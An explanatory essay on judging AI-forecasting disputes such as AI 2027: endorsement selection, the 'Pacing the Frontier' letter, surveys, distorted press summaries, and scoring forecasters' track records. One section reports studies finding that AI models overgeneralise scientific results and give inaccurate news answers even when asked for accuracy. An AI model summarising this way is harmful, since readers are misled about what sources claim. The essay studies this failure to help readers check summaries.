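Readers mostly see endorsements that someone chose to show them. AI 2027 was sent in draft to hundreds of people. It thanks about 80 who agreed to be thanked, and quotes one of them on its front page. Suppose there were 200 reviewers. If the work were good enough for 20% of them to recommend it in public, there would almost certainly be at least one recommendation to quote. If it were so poor that only 1% would recommend it, the chance of at least one would still be 87% (1 − 0.99^200). A single glowing quotation is therefore only about 1.15 times as likely for the good work as for the poor work. The proportion of reviewers who would recommend the work would be far more informative, but it is hardly ever published.

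Authors can partly correct for this by publicising their critics. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* quotes a podcast host who called the scenario "quite a masterpiece", but most of it covers objections and replies. The project concedes to Peter Johnson, the Reddit user who started the model at 15 nanoseconds, that it built the superexponential trend in a "quick-and-dirty way". It also lists people willing to bet against it. Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2028. A bet is a somewhat better sign of sincere belief than a quotation because the bettor loses money if wrong, though $100 is not much.

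### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Collective statements raise the same questions on a larger scale. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their reasons were that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results.

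The letter mainly supports a limited policy. The signatories want governments to have the means to slow down, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) goes further than the letter in its headline and opening sentence. The signatories also endorse the conclusion that the risk is real, but attach no date or probability to it. The letter contains no calculation that anyone could have checked.

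Comments by individual signatories show how much people who sign the same letter can disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" and thinks survival depends on slowing it. His colleague Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't know whether or when a slowdown may be necessary and wants a plan in case it is. A third OpenAI employee signed but opposes any stop to development, and a fourth, Micah Carroll, thinks an indefinite ban may become urgent. Together they support only what the most cautious of them was willing to sign. Mowshowitz, who admires the letter, considers one of its key phrases ambiguous "on purpose" and thinks stronger wording would have lost many signatures. Fortune (2026) found the language careful and slightly vague. In general, the more people sign a statement, the less you can infer about what any one of them believes beyond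 its literal words.

The number of signatures has to be judged against the number of people who could have signed. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
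| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The other 96% did not necessarily disagree. Many may not have seen the letter in time or avoid signing things, and many employees don't work on AI research. But employees who considered the risk small had nothing to sign, so the letter doesn't show how opinion was divided inside the companies.

About half of the letter's signatures came from Anthropic, which endorsed the letter and whose chief executive signed it. Anthropic's employees risked little by signing, and they share colleagues, internal measurements and a company culture that takes these dangers seriously. If the correlation between any two signatories' opinions about the risk were only 0.1, the 1,171 people on the list in late July would be worth about 10 independent ones. A Meta employee's signature may be worth more than an Anthropic employee's because Meta, which declined to comment when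 CNN asked, gave its signatories less backing.

The letter is strong evidence for one of its factual claims, that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Its signatories include the people who run that research, and they know what their companies believe. To judge whether the companies are right, it would be better to look at their measurements than at the number of signatories.

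It helps to look for dissent from both directions. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause and welcomed it, but thought it understated the danger. He compared its opening hope of "a dramatically better future" to engineers praising the commutes a bridge would allow while disagreeing about how likely it was to collapse. He would have written that society may need the option to stop. One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the letter would work, because the US government won't cede control over a military technology, and compared the letter to physicists' petitions against nuclear weapons. These objections don't conflict, because Soares disputes the wording of the conclusion and the reader disputes the policy's chances.

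In September 2026 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the employees had. In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to agree on a pace immediately and said coordinated pacing was likely the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. These lawmakers know how much political support such rules have. On the technical risk they presumably rely on researchers, including some of those who signed in July, so they add little to the case that the risk is real. A large number of signatures doesn't strengthen that case by itself either. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that over 50,000 people had endorsed a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, more than 40 times as many as signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Those endorsements are a sign of public support for the policy, but most of the public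 has no special knowledge of how fast AI research will go.

### Joint papers and surveys

Co-writing a paper is a bigger commitment than signing a few sentences, because it means putting one's name to an argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Bengio and Pachocki, along with others, co-wrote a September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI research would speed up their own development. Press accounts of it led with the famous names. But readers can't tell from a long author list who checked a given number, as Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors shows. A reader who wants support for a particular extrapolation needs to find out which authors made it and whether anyone else reworked it. Pachocki had also signed the July letter, so anyone who cites the letter and the paper as two bodies of expert opinion is counting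 him twice.

Interviews let people give, in their own words, reasons and reservations that a joint statement would leave out. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). With only 25 people, though, the choice of whom to interview matters a lot.

Surveys reduce the selection problem further, because researchers invite a defined group and report the views of everyone who replies. The best known in this field comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly asked machine learning researchers for forecasts. For the 2023 edition, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending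 on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Unless those who replied differed greatly from those who did not, concern about extinction was common among AI researchers, not just among people who sign letters.

The same survey shows why such numbers should not be used as forecasts. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. With thousands of respondents, individual errors had almost cancelled out, but the effect of the wording was common to the respondents, so adding more of them would not have removed it.

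## Relying on summaries

Most people learn about a forecast or critique from a summary, such as a news article, a blog post or an AI system's answer. A summary misleads when it leaves out a condition that the conclusion depends on, or replaces one quantity with another that sounds similar.

### The AI Futures forecasts in the newspapers

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had changed his mind about when AI might destroy humanity. The project had just replaced the AI 2027 timelines model with one that gave later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* opens by reporting that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's report, the team now expected fully autonomous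 coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034.

AI Futures Project replied with a list of mistakes:

- The Guardian, Inc. and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027.
- The Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the team's old most likely year with the new model's output at middle settings.
- The same four newspapers presented dates based on Eli Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

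Comparing the dates can greatly exaggerate a change. If a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year (the mode) comes before its median. Suppose a forecaster takes the old forecast below and moves every probability one year later. The numbers are invented, and no single year after 2031 gets more than 8%.

| Year of arrival | Old forecast | Running total | New forecast | Running total |
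|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 15% | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| 2029 | 12% | 45% | 15% | 33% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% | 10% | 55% |
| 2032 or later | 37% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

The old mode is 2027 and the old median, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 2030. The new mode is 2028 and the new median is 2031. Comparing mode with mode or median with median correctly shows a shift of one year. Comparing the old mode with the new median gives four years, but three of those are the gap between the old mode and the old median.

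The newspapers' new dates came from running the model with every input at its middle value, so they weren't medians either. The median of many runs with random inputs can be a significantly different date.

According to the project's own record, between April 2025 and January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of roughly two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, a delay of roughly three and a half. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but a reader could not learn from them by how much.

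Lifland's own forecast differed from the dates the model produced with his settings, because he adjusts its output for important factors he thinks it leaves out. His median for AGI was January 2035, and superintelligence can't arrive before AGI, so 2034 could not have been his median for superintelligence.

The team accepts part of the blame. It calls the comparison wrong "but tricky", because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The model's website stated whose settings it showed, but the team has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's. The title "AI 2027" probably added to the confusion. But on 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the coverage, Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to the introduction of AI 2027 explaining that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

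The articles also included some evidence against their own account. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's comment that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 and "now they are a bit longer still", along with his own estimate of around 2030. The words "a bit longer" were a reason to doubt that the team's view had changed much. When an article quotes the author directly, it is worth checking whether the quotation fits the headline.

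Retelling a summary can lose more of the original's caveats. In *「超級智慧」摧毀人類?*, published in Taiwan's Liberty Times, 管 (2026) kept the Guardian's point that 2027 was only the most likely year for AI to reach fully autonomous coding and that some of the team expected it to take longer. HotNews.ro, working from the same Guardian report, wrote that the team had named 2027 as the year this would happen, though it added that the scenario was only one possibility.

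The error was still around in October 2026, when *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. His median was 2027 until January 2025 and 2028 when AI 2027 came out. It never moved to 2034, a date that had originally referred to superintelligence. By the time Voss wrote, the AI 2027 project had twice moved its forecasts earlier.

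### The intelligence explosion paper in the press

The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and others is harder to summarise, because its main numbers depend on several conditions. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI systems that take over AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence "mixed and in some cases indirect" and discuss four obstacles:

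- discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones;
- computing power and data may run short;
- some tasks may resist automation;
- some steps take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more.

They also report that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate months-long R&D projects by mid-2028.

Their most quotable result is that progress could become ten times faster within about 1.5 years, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 1.5 years start only once AI has taken over all AI R&D. From then on, software quality doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings take

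4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

This is the same kind of series as the shrinking doublings in AI 2027. The 76% comes from historical estimates of how strongly extra research effort speeds up progress, a quantity called *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one down to 0.38. The calculation also ignores shortages of computing power and data.

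Four news accounts appeared within a day: Olson's *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026), for Axios; Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), from Brazil; Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), for The Next Web; and 정's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (2026), for the South Korean site iNews24.

| Account | Kept | Dropped or changed |
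|---|---|---|
| Olson, Axios | The obstacles and the uncertainty | Changed "could" to "will" in the main claim; garbled one obstacle |
| Exame | Several obstacles, the uncertainty, and the condition that nothing stalls the process | Dropped "after full automation" from the 1.5 years, and "tentative" from the mid-2028 projection |
| Stan, The Next Web | "Could" in the main claim, and "some tentative extrapolations" | Softened "will" to "could" in the mid-2028 projection |
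| 정, iNews24 | Human extinction as the most extreme outcome | Dropped the obstacles and the uncertainty; gave the projection as the researchers' own judgement |

Olson both overstated and understated the paper's claims. He wrote that, according to the paper, AI models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, which is stronger than anything the paper claims. He later wrote that the paper calls it "far from certain", which is weaker than the paper's phrase, "much uncertainty". He also described one obstacle as diminishing returns "from expanding capabilities", but the paper means diminishing returns to research.

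The condition that Exame dropped affects the date. The authors count 1.5 years from full automation, for which they give no date. If full automation came in January 2030, they would expect progress to be ten times faster by mid-2031. Without the condition, a Brazilian reader could count from September 2026 and expect this by spring 2028. The headline of a Chinese account, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, also mentions the five weeks without this condition, but the article includes it.

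The mid-2028 projection changed most in 정's article, which reports that the researchers judged AI could automate most months-long projects within two years. Chan and colleagues explain in a note that the projection extends the recent growth of METR's 50% time horizons, but they don't mention the success rate, so the claim had lost a qualification before any journalist saw it. A system that succeeds at half of a set of test tasks hasn't automated the work as most readers would understand it.

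Authors and their institutions drop qualifications too. The summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) published by GovAI, the lead author's institute, repeats one of the paper's sentences almost word for word but leaves out that the evidence is "sometimes mixed". The paper's abstract calls the evidence "preliminary" but doesn't say it is mixed, so someone who checked the summary against the abstract would not notice the omission.

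Lack of space doesn't explain these omissions. Diario TI's short Spanish article *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere* reports that the evidence is preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, lists the obstacles, and notes that the authors don't present the scenario as inevitable.

### How often summaries go wrong

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Researchers have measured error rates for press releases, AI summaries of science and AI answers about the news, though none of these studies covered disputes about formal models.

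In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
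|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study can't prove that the press releases caused it, since some findings may be easier to exaggerate. But five newspapers repeating a claim from the same press release are close to being one source. The study also measured exaggeration against the original papers, so it could not detect exaggeration in the papers themselves.

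AI systems have a similar tendency. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original texts in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They looked for summaries that drew broader conclusions than the original, as when a result about the patients in one trial becomes a result about patients in general. Most of the models did this even when explicitly asked for accuracy. Three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

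The newer models in the test tended to do worse than the older ones. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but a reader shouldn't assume that a newer system has solved the problem.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers about current events from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious problems with sources in 31%, and major inaccuracies, such as invented or outdated details, in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. Broadcasters lose audience to AI assistants, so they have an interest in such results. The 45% is also a share of answers, not the share of statements that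 were wrong.

Errors also add up when people summarise summaries. Suppose a claim depends on three conditions and a summary has an 80% chance of including each one. It will include all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). After a second summary based on the first, all three will remain about a quarter of the time (0.64³ = 26%). The 80% is invented, but the calculation shows why a reader should look for the earliest version they can understand.

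### How to test a summary

A reader can test a summary without reading or understanding the whole original.

1. Pick the one or two claims in the summary that would affect your decision.
2. Find the original and read its abstract, its conclusion and whatever it contains about limitations. Then search the rest, including the notes, for the numbers in your claims. In the intelligence explosion paper, the wide ranges for *r* are in a note.
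3. Put each claim beside the original sentence and compare them word by word. Check the verb ("could" or "will"), the conditions, the unit, the milestone, the type of date (mode or median) and whose view it is.
4. Read a summary by someone on the other side. If opponents describe a claim in the same way, the description is probably right. Where they differ, go back to the original passage.
5. Ask whether the person summarised would accept the summary, and look for a published reply.

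In the AI Futures case, the third step would have caught all three kinds of mistake. It also works on numbers you can't evaluate. You can see that "after full automation" is missing without knowing how anyone estimated *r*.

The last step is the least conclusive. Titotal let Lifland check his critique for factual errors before publishing it, so the critique is less likely to misdescribe the model in ways Lifland would notice. But authors may reject an accurate summary because it is unflattering, or accept one that makes their evidence look stronger than it is, as GovAI's summary does. An objection counts for more if it points to a specific sentence that readers can compare with the original.

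For an AI summary, it's better to give the system the document itself, since an answer from memory may draw on press accounts. Peters and Chin-Yee's results suggest that asking the system to be accurate isn't enough. It's more useful to ask it to copy out the exact sentence behind each claim, along with any nearby conditions. The reader can then search the document for those sentences. If a sentence isn't there, the system has misquoted or invented it. If it is there, the paragraph around it is still worth reading, because the system may have copied the claim correctly but missed a condition.

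## Using the participants' track records

Goldman thought an expert's track record was perhaps the best evidence a novice can get, and the AI 2027 dispute offers an unusual amount of it. The scenario made forecasts for 2025 and 2026, its lead author had published a similar scenario in 2021, and several other groups made predictions about the same events. Scoring these records takes some care, and even a good score may be weak evidence on the question in dispute.

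### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can announce a 30% chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

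The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

In this invented example, three people forecast the same ten events. Four of the first five events happened, and two of the last five.

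| Forecaster | First five events | Last five events | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% each | 60% each | 0.24 |
| B | 80% each | 40% each | 0.20 |
| C | 100% each | 0% each | 0.30 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B does better because she could tell the more likely events from the less likely ones. C favored the same outcome as B on every question, so a simple count of correct answers would give them both seven out of ten. But his certainty gives him a worse Brier score than A, who could not tell the events apart.

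Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can get a good score by choosing easy ones.

### How little a short record proves

Most people who argue about AI have not published enough probabilities for anyone to calculate a Brier score, so readers usually count hits. Suppose a source got 8 of 10 forecasts right, and you want to know whether it is generally right 80% of the time or only 60%. Each hit is 0.8/0.6 times as likely from the better source, and each miss is 0.2/0.4 times as likely. The likelihood ratio is therefore

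(0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)² ≈ 2.5

A reader who thought the two equally likely should now be about 71% confident that this is the better source. If the source had got 7 right instead of 8, the likelihood ratio would be 0.94, which very slightly favours its being the worse one. A grader's decision about a single doubtful forecast can therefore remove all the evidence in the source's favour. With 80 right out of 100, the ratio would be over 9,000, but hardly anyone in these disputes has 100 graded forecasts.

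The calculation also assumes the forecasts are independent. If all ten depend on whether language models keep improving quickly, they will mostly come true or fail together. In the extreme case the ten count as one forecast, and the ratio is only 1.3 (0.8/0.6).

### Faults in keeping score

Graders have to decide what a vague forecast meant. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, tries to prevent this by specifying an event, a threshold and a deadline in its predictions. Even so, when its authors graded ten of their forecasts from 2025, they recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if the partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. They warn readers to be suspicious of the partial hits, and publish a reason for each verdict so that others can disagree. A reader scoring someone's record can calculate the rate both ways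 and check whether the conclusion changes.

People remember successful forecasters better than unsuccessful ones, as they do with outside critics. If 1,000 people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 55 of them would get at least eight right, and theirs are the records people would mention. You can reduce this problem by scoring every prediction in a document the forecaster published beforehand, instead of a list of successes compiled later. Some of the problem remains, since you may have heard of the document only because its predictions turned out well.

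### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about AI for each year from 2022 to 2026. The essay later served as a credential. The introduction to AI 2027 lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of scenario co-writer Scott Alexander, says of the 2021 essay that "He got it all right" but then lists exceptions. For example, the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not in 2024 as the essay predicted, and AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025.

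*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is the best check on this reputation. In it, an outsider tries to grade every meaningful prediction for 2022 to 2024 in the original essay.

| Year | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

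Two column totals in the original table are wrong, given as 8 and 6 instead of 9 and 7. The assessor also reports an average mark of 1.43 out of 2, but the counts in the table give 1.34. These errors are small, but the grading was also rough. The assessor spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

Getting just over half fully right is still impressive for a detailed story, because Kokotajlo did not mean every sentence as a confident prediction and some of the hits were far from obvious in 2021. For example, he expected companies to earn back their training costs within about a year, and he was about right on how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. We lack a good comparison. The assessor mentions that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale,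 but concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average.

The assessor had the impression that Kokotajlo was more accurate about technology than about its effects on society. Interviewed for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, though he thought his predictions weren't quantitative enough to judge properly. He had also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate ideological camps. He first said that he had "basically missed this", but later thought it possible that the propaganda was as big as he had predicted and nobody had noticed. Readers can't tell which is right, because his essay gave no way to measure how big the propaganda was.

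Kokotajlo told Collier that he got "kind of lucky" with the exact years. His record is decent evidence that he can predict the direction of AI technology over the next few years, but weaker evidence that he can predict the timing.

### How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 turned out

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. For each numerical prediction, Kokotajlo's team estimated how fast events had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65.

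| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Dividing the waiting times by 0.65 gives the scenario's dates at a pace of 0.65. In AI 2027, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 was 21 months away, which becomes 32 months, or December 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months away, which becomes 51 months, or mid-2029. AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power to slow, so it put the same period slightly later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

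The 0.65 depends on how you average. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team first averaged within categories and then across them, which gave between 0.58 and 0.66. A plain average of all 15 would have given 0.75, and the median was 0.84.

The project raised its estimate to about 0.75 in July 2026, and AI Futures Project reported a range of 0.7 to 0.9 in August. Not all of this increase came from faster progress, because the August grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified. There were also new misses, such as the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, and the team wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure for this.

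The hardest grade to interpret is for AI research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. A review on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, and noted its grade of only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they thought AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.2 in April 2025 and expected 1.5 by the time of the grading. They later decide that the factor was really 1.0 at the start and is 1.25 now. Measured from their old starting point, uplift has risen by 0.05 out of an expected 0.3, which is 17%. But the actual rise was 0.25, which is 83% of what they expected. The 17% shows that they had misjudged how useful AI already was, and the 83% shows that its usefulness was growing nearly as fast as they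 thought.

Nobody can observe uplift directly, so here the forecasters compared one of their own guesses with another. The rest of the self-grading looks fairly honest. They chose the less flattering average and published a spreadsheet with every verdict. They also admitted that some of the descriptive predictions they marked correct were already true when they wrote them, so their statement that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace is weaker evidence than it sounds.

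### What the grading means for the two sides

The most relevant grade for the 2025 dispute is for time horizons, and it has two versions. Measured 80% time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the AI 2027 website. AI Futures Project now says that curve contained an error.

This supports titotal's complaint about that graph, because anyone who judged the forecasters by their best-known graph would have concluded that their model was far too fast.

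The 1.04 counts in the forecasters' favour, because AI systems kept up with one of the model's fast runs for the first nine months or so. But nine months is too short to distinguish the superexponential curve that titotal criticised from steady growth, so the result doesn't vindicate that curve. If both curves start at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and any help from AI is left out, then after nine months steady doubling gives a time horizon of 60 minutes and shrinking doubling times give 65. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, which is a factor of two in each direction. After two years the same curves would give about 10 hours and 38 hours, so the data from 2027 will be a better test, if METR can still measure such long tasks.

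The overall pace of 0.65 doesn't count against the forecasters' medians either, because the scenario was faster than most of them expected. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, at least 57 months after publication, while the scenario reached one in about 23 months. By the same rough division, his forecast amounted to a pace of 0.4 or less, so events in 2025 moved faster than he had expected. Lifland says his 2030 median now looks more right than the December 2028 that his model gave him. He was comparing both dates with his current forecast, though, because the superhuman coder hadn't yet arrived.

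A forecast's grade also depends on which tasks are used to measure progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about their own use of AI. He finds that the real research tasks AI can complete at OpenAI are far shorter than AI 2027 projected, and that their length grew much more slowly between June and October. METR's tasks are the fair measure of the forecast as written, because the time horizon method extrapolated METR's trend. Naam's evidence bears on whether long horizons on those tasks mean that AI can do a researcher's work, which is the assumption that makes the forecast interesting. Lifland had allowed for a gap between the two in 2025 by setting a much higher threshold than Jurkovic's.

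Titotal can't be graded on forecasting here because he endorsed no forecast, not even one of his own six curves. He therefore earns no credit if one of them turns out right, or when AI 2027 runs behind schedule. Readers can still grade his claims about the model. Most of his claims about the code held up, but he withdrew one accusation and got at least one piece of arithmetic wrong. That is a good record for a critic of other people's models, but it doesn't show how well he would predict AI progress.

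Some sceptics have published predictions that could prove wrong. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI won't outperform most AI researchers or coders. It also rejects AI 2027's forecast that, by July 2027, AI will be able to make games of 2025 quality in a single month. Readers will be able to check the prediction about games, but the paper's prediction that language models will still be "very stupid" will be much harder to grade.

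### How well groups of forecasters have done

If one person's record is too short to prove much, it helps to know how similar people usually do. In the classic study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were on average little better than chance and less accurate than simple rules such as projecting the recent trend forward. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on several.

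Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments, whose top performers became known as superforecasters. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought superforecasters together with specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to forecast threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups had four months to argue and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

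By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups had badly underestimated AI.

| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
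| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These four events all depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would have got all four wrong. If you ignore this and multiply the ratios as though the events were independent, the evidence favours the specialists by about 65 to 1. If you treat them as a single event and compare the average probabilities (24.6% and 9.7%), it favours them by only about 2.5 to 1. The truth is in between, probably nearer the lower figure.

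Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, and assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. The forecasters did not underestimate progress in every technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

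Later results on AI point the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts repeatedly. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd says he underestimated it too.

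People who follow AI closely have done better at forecasting benchmark results. In a post written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 in AI Digest's survey. About three quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
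|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

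The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, where they had a trend to extend. They did worse on AI's effects on the world. Revenue was nearly twice what they predicted, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. The sample is small, but the results resemble the pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay.

### Whether accuracy carries over to unprecedented risks

Readers usually have questions that no track record covers, such as whether AI will automate its own development within a few years or whether people would lose control of it. A good record on benchmarks helps only if the same skill applies to those questions.

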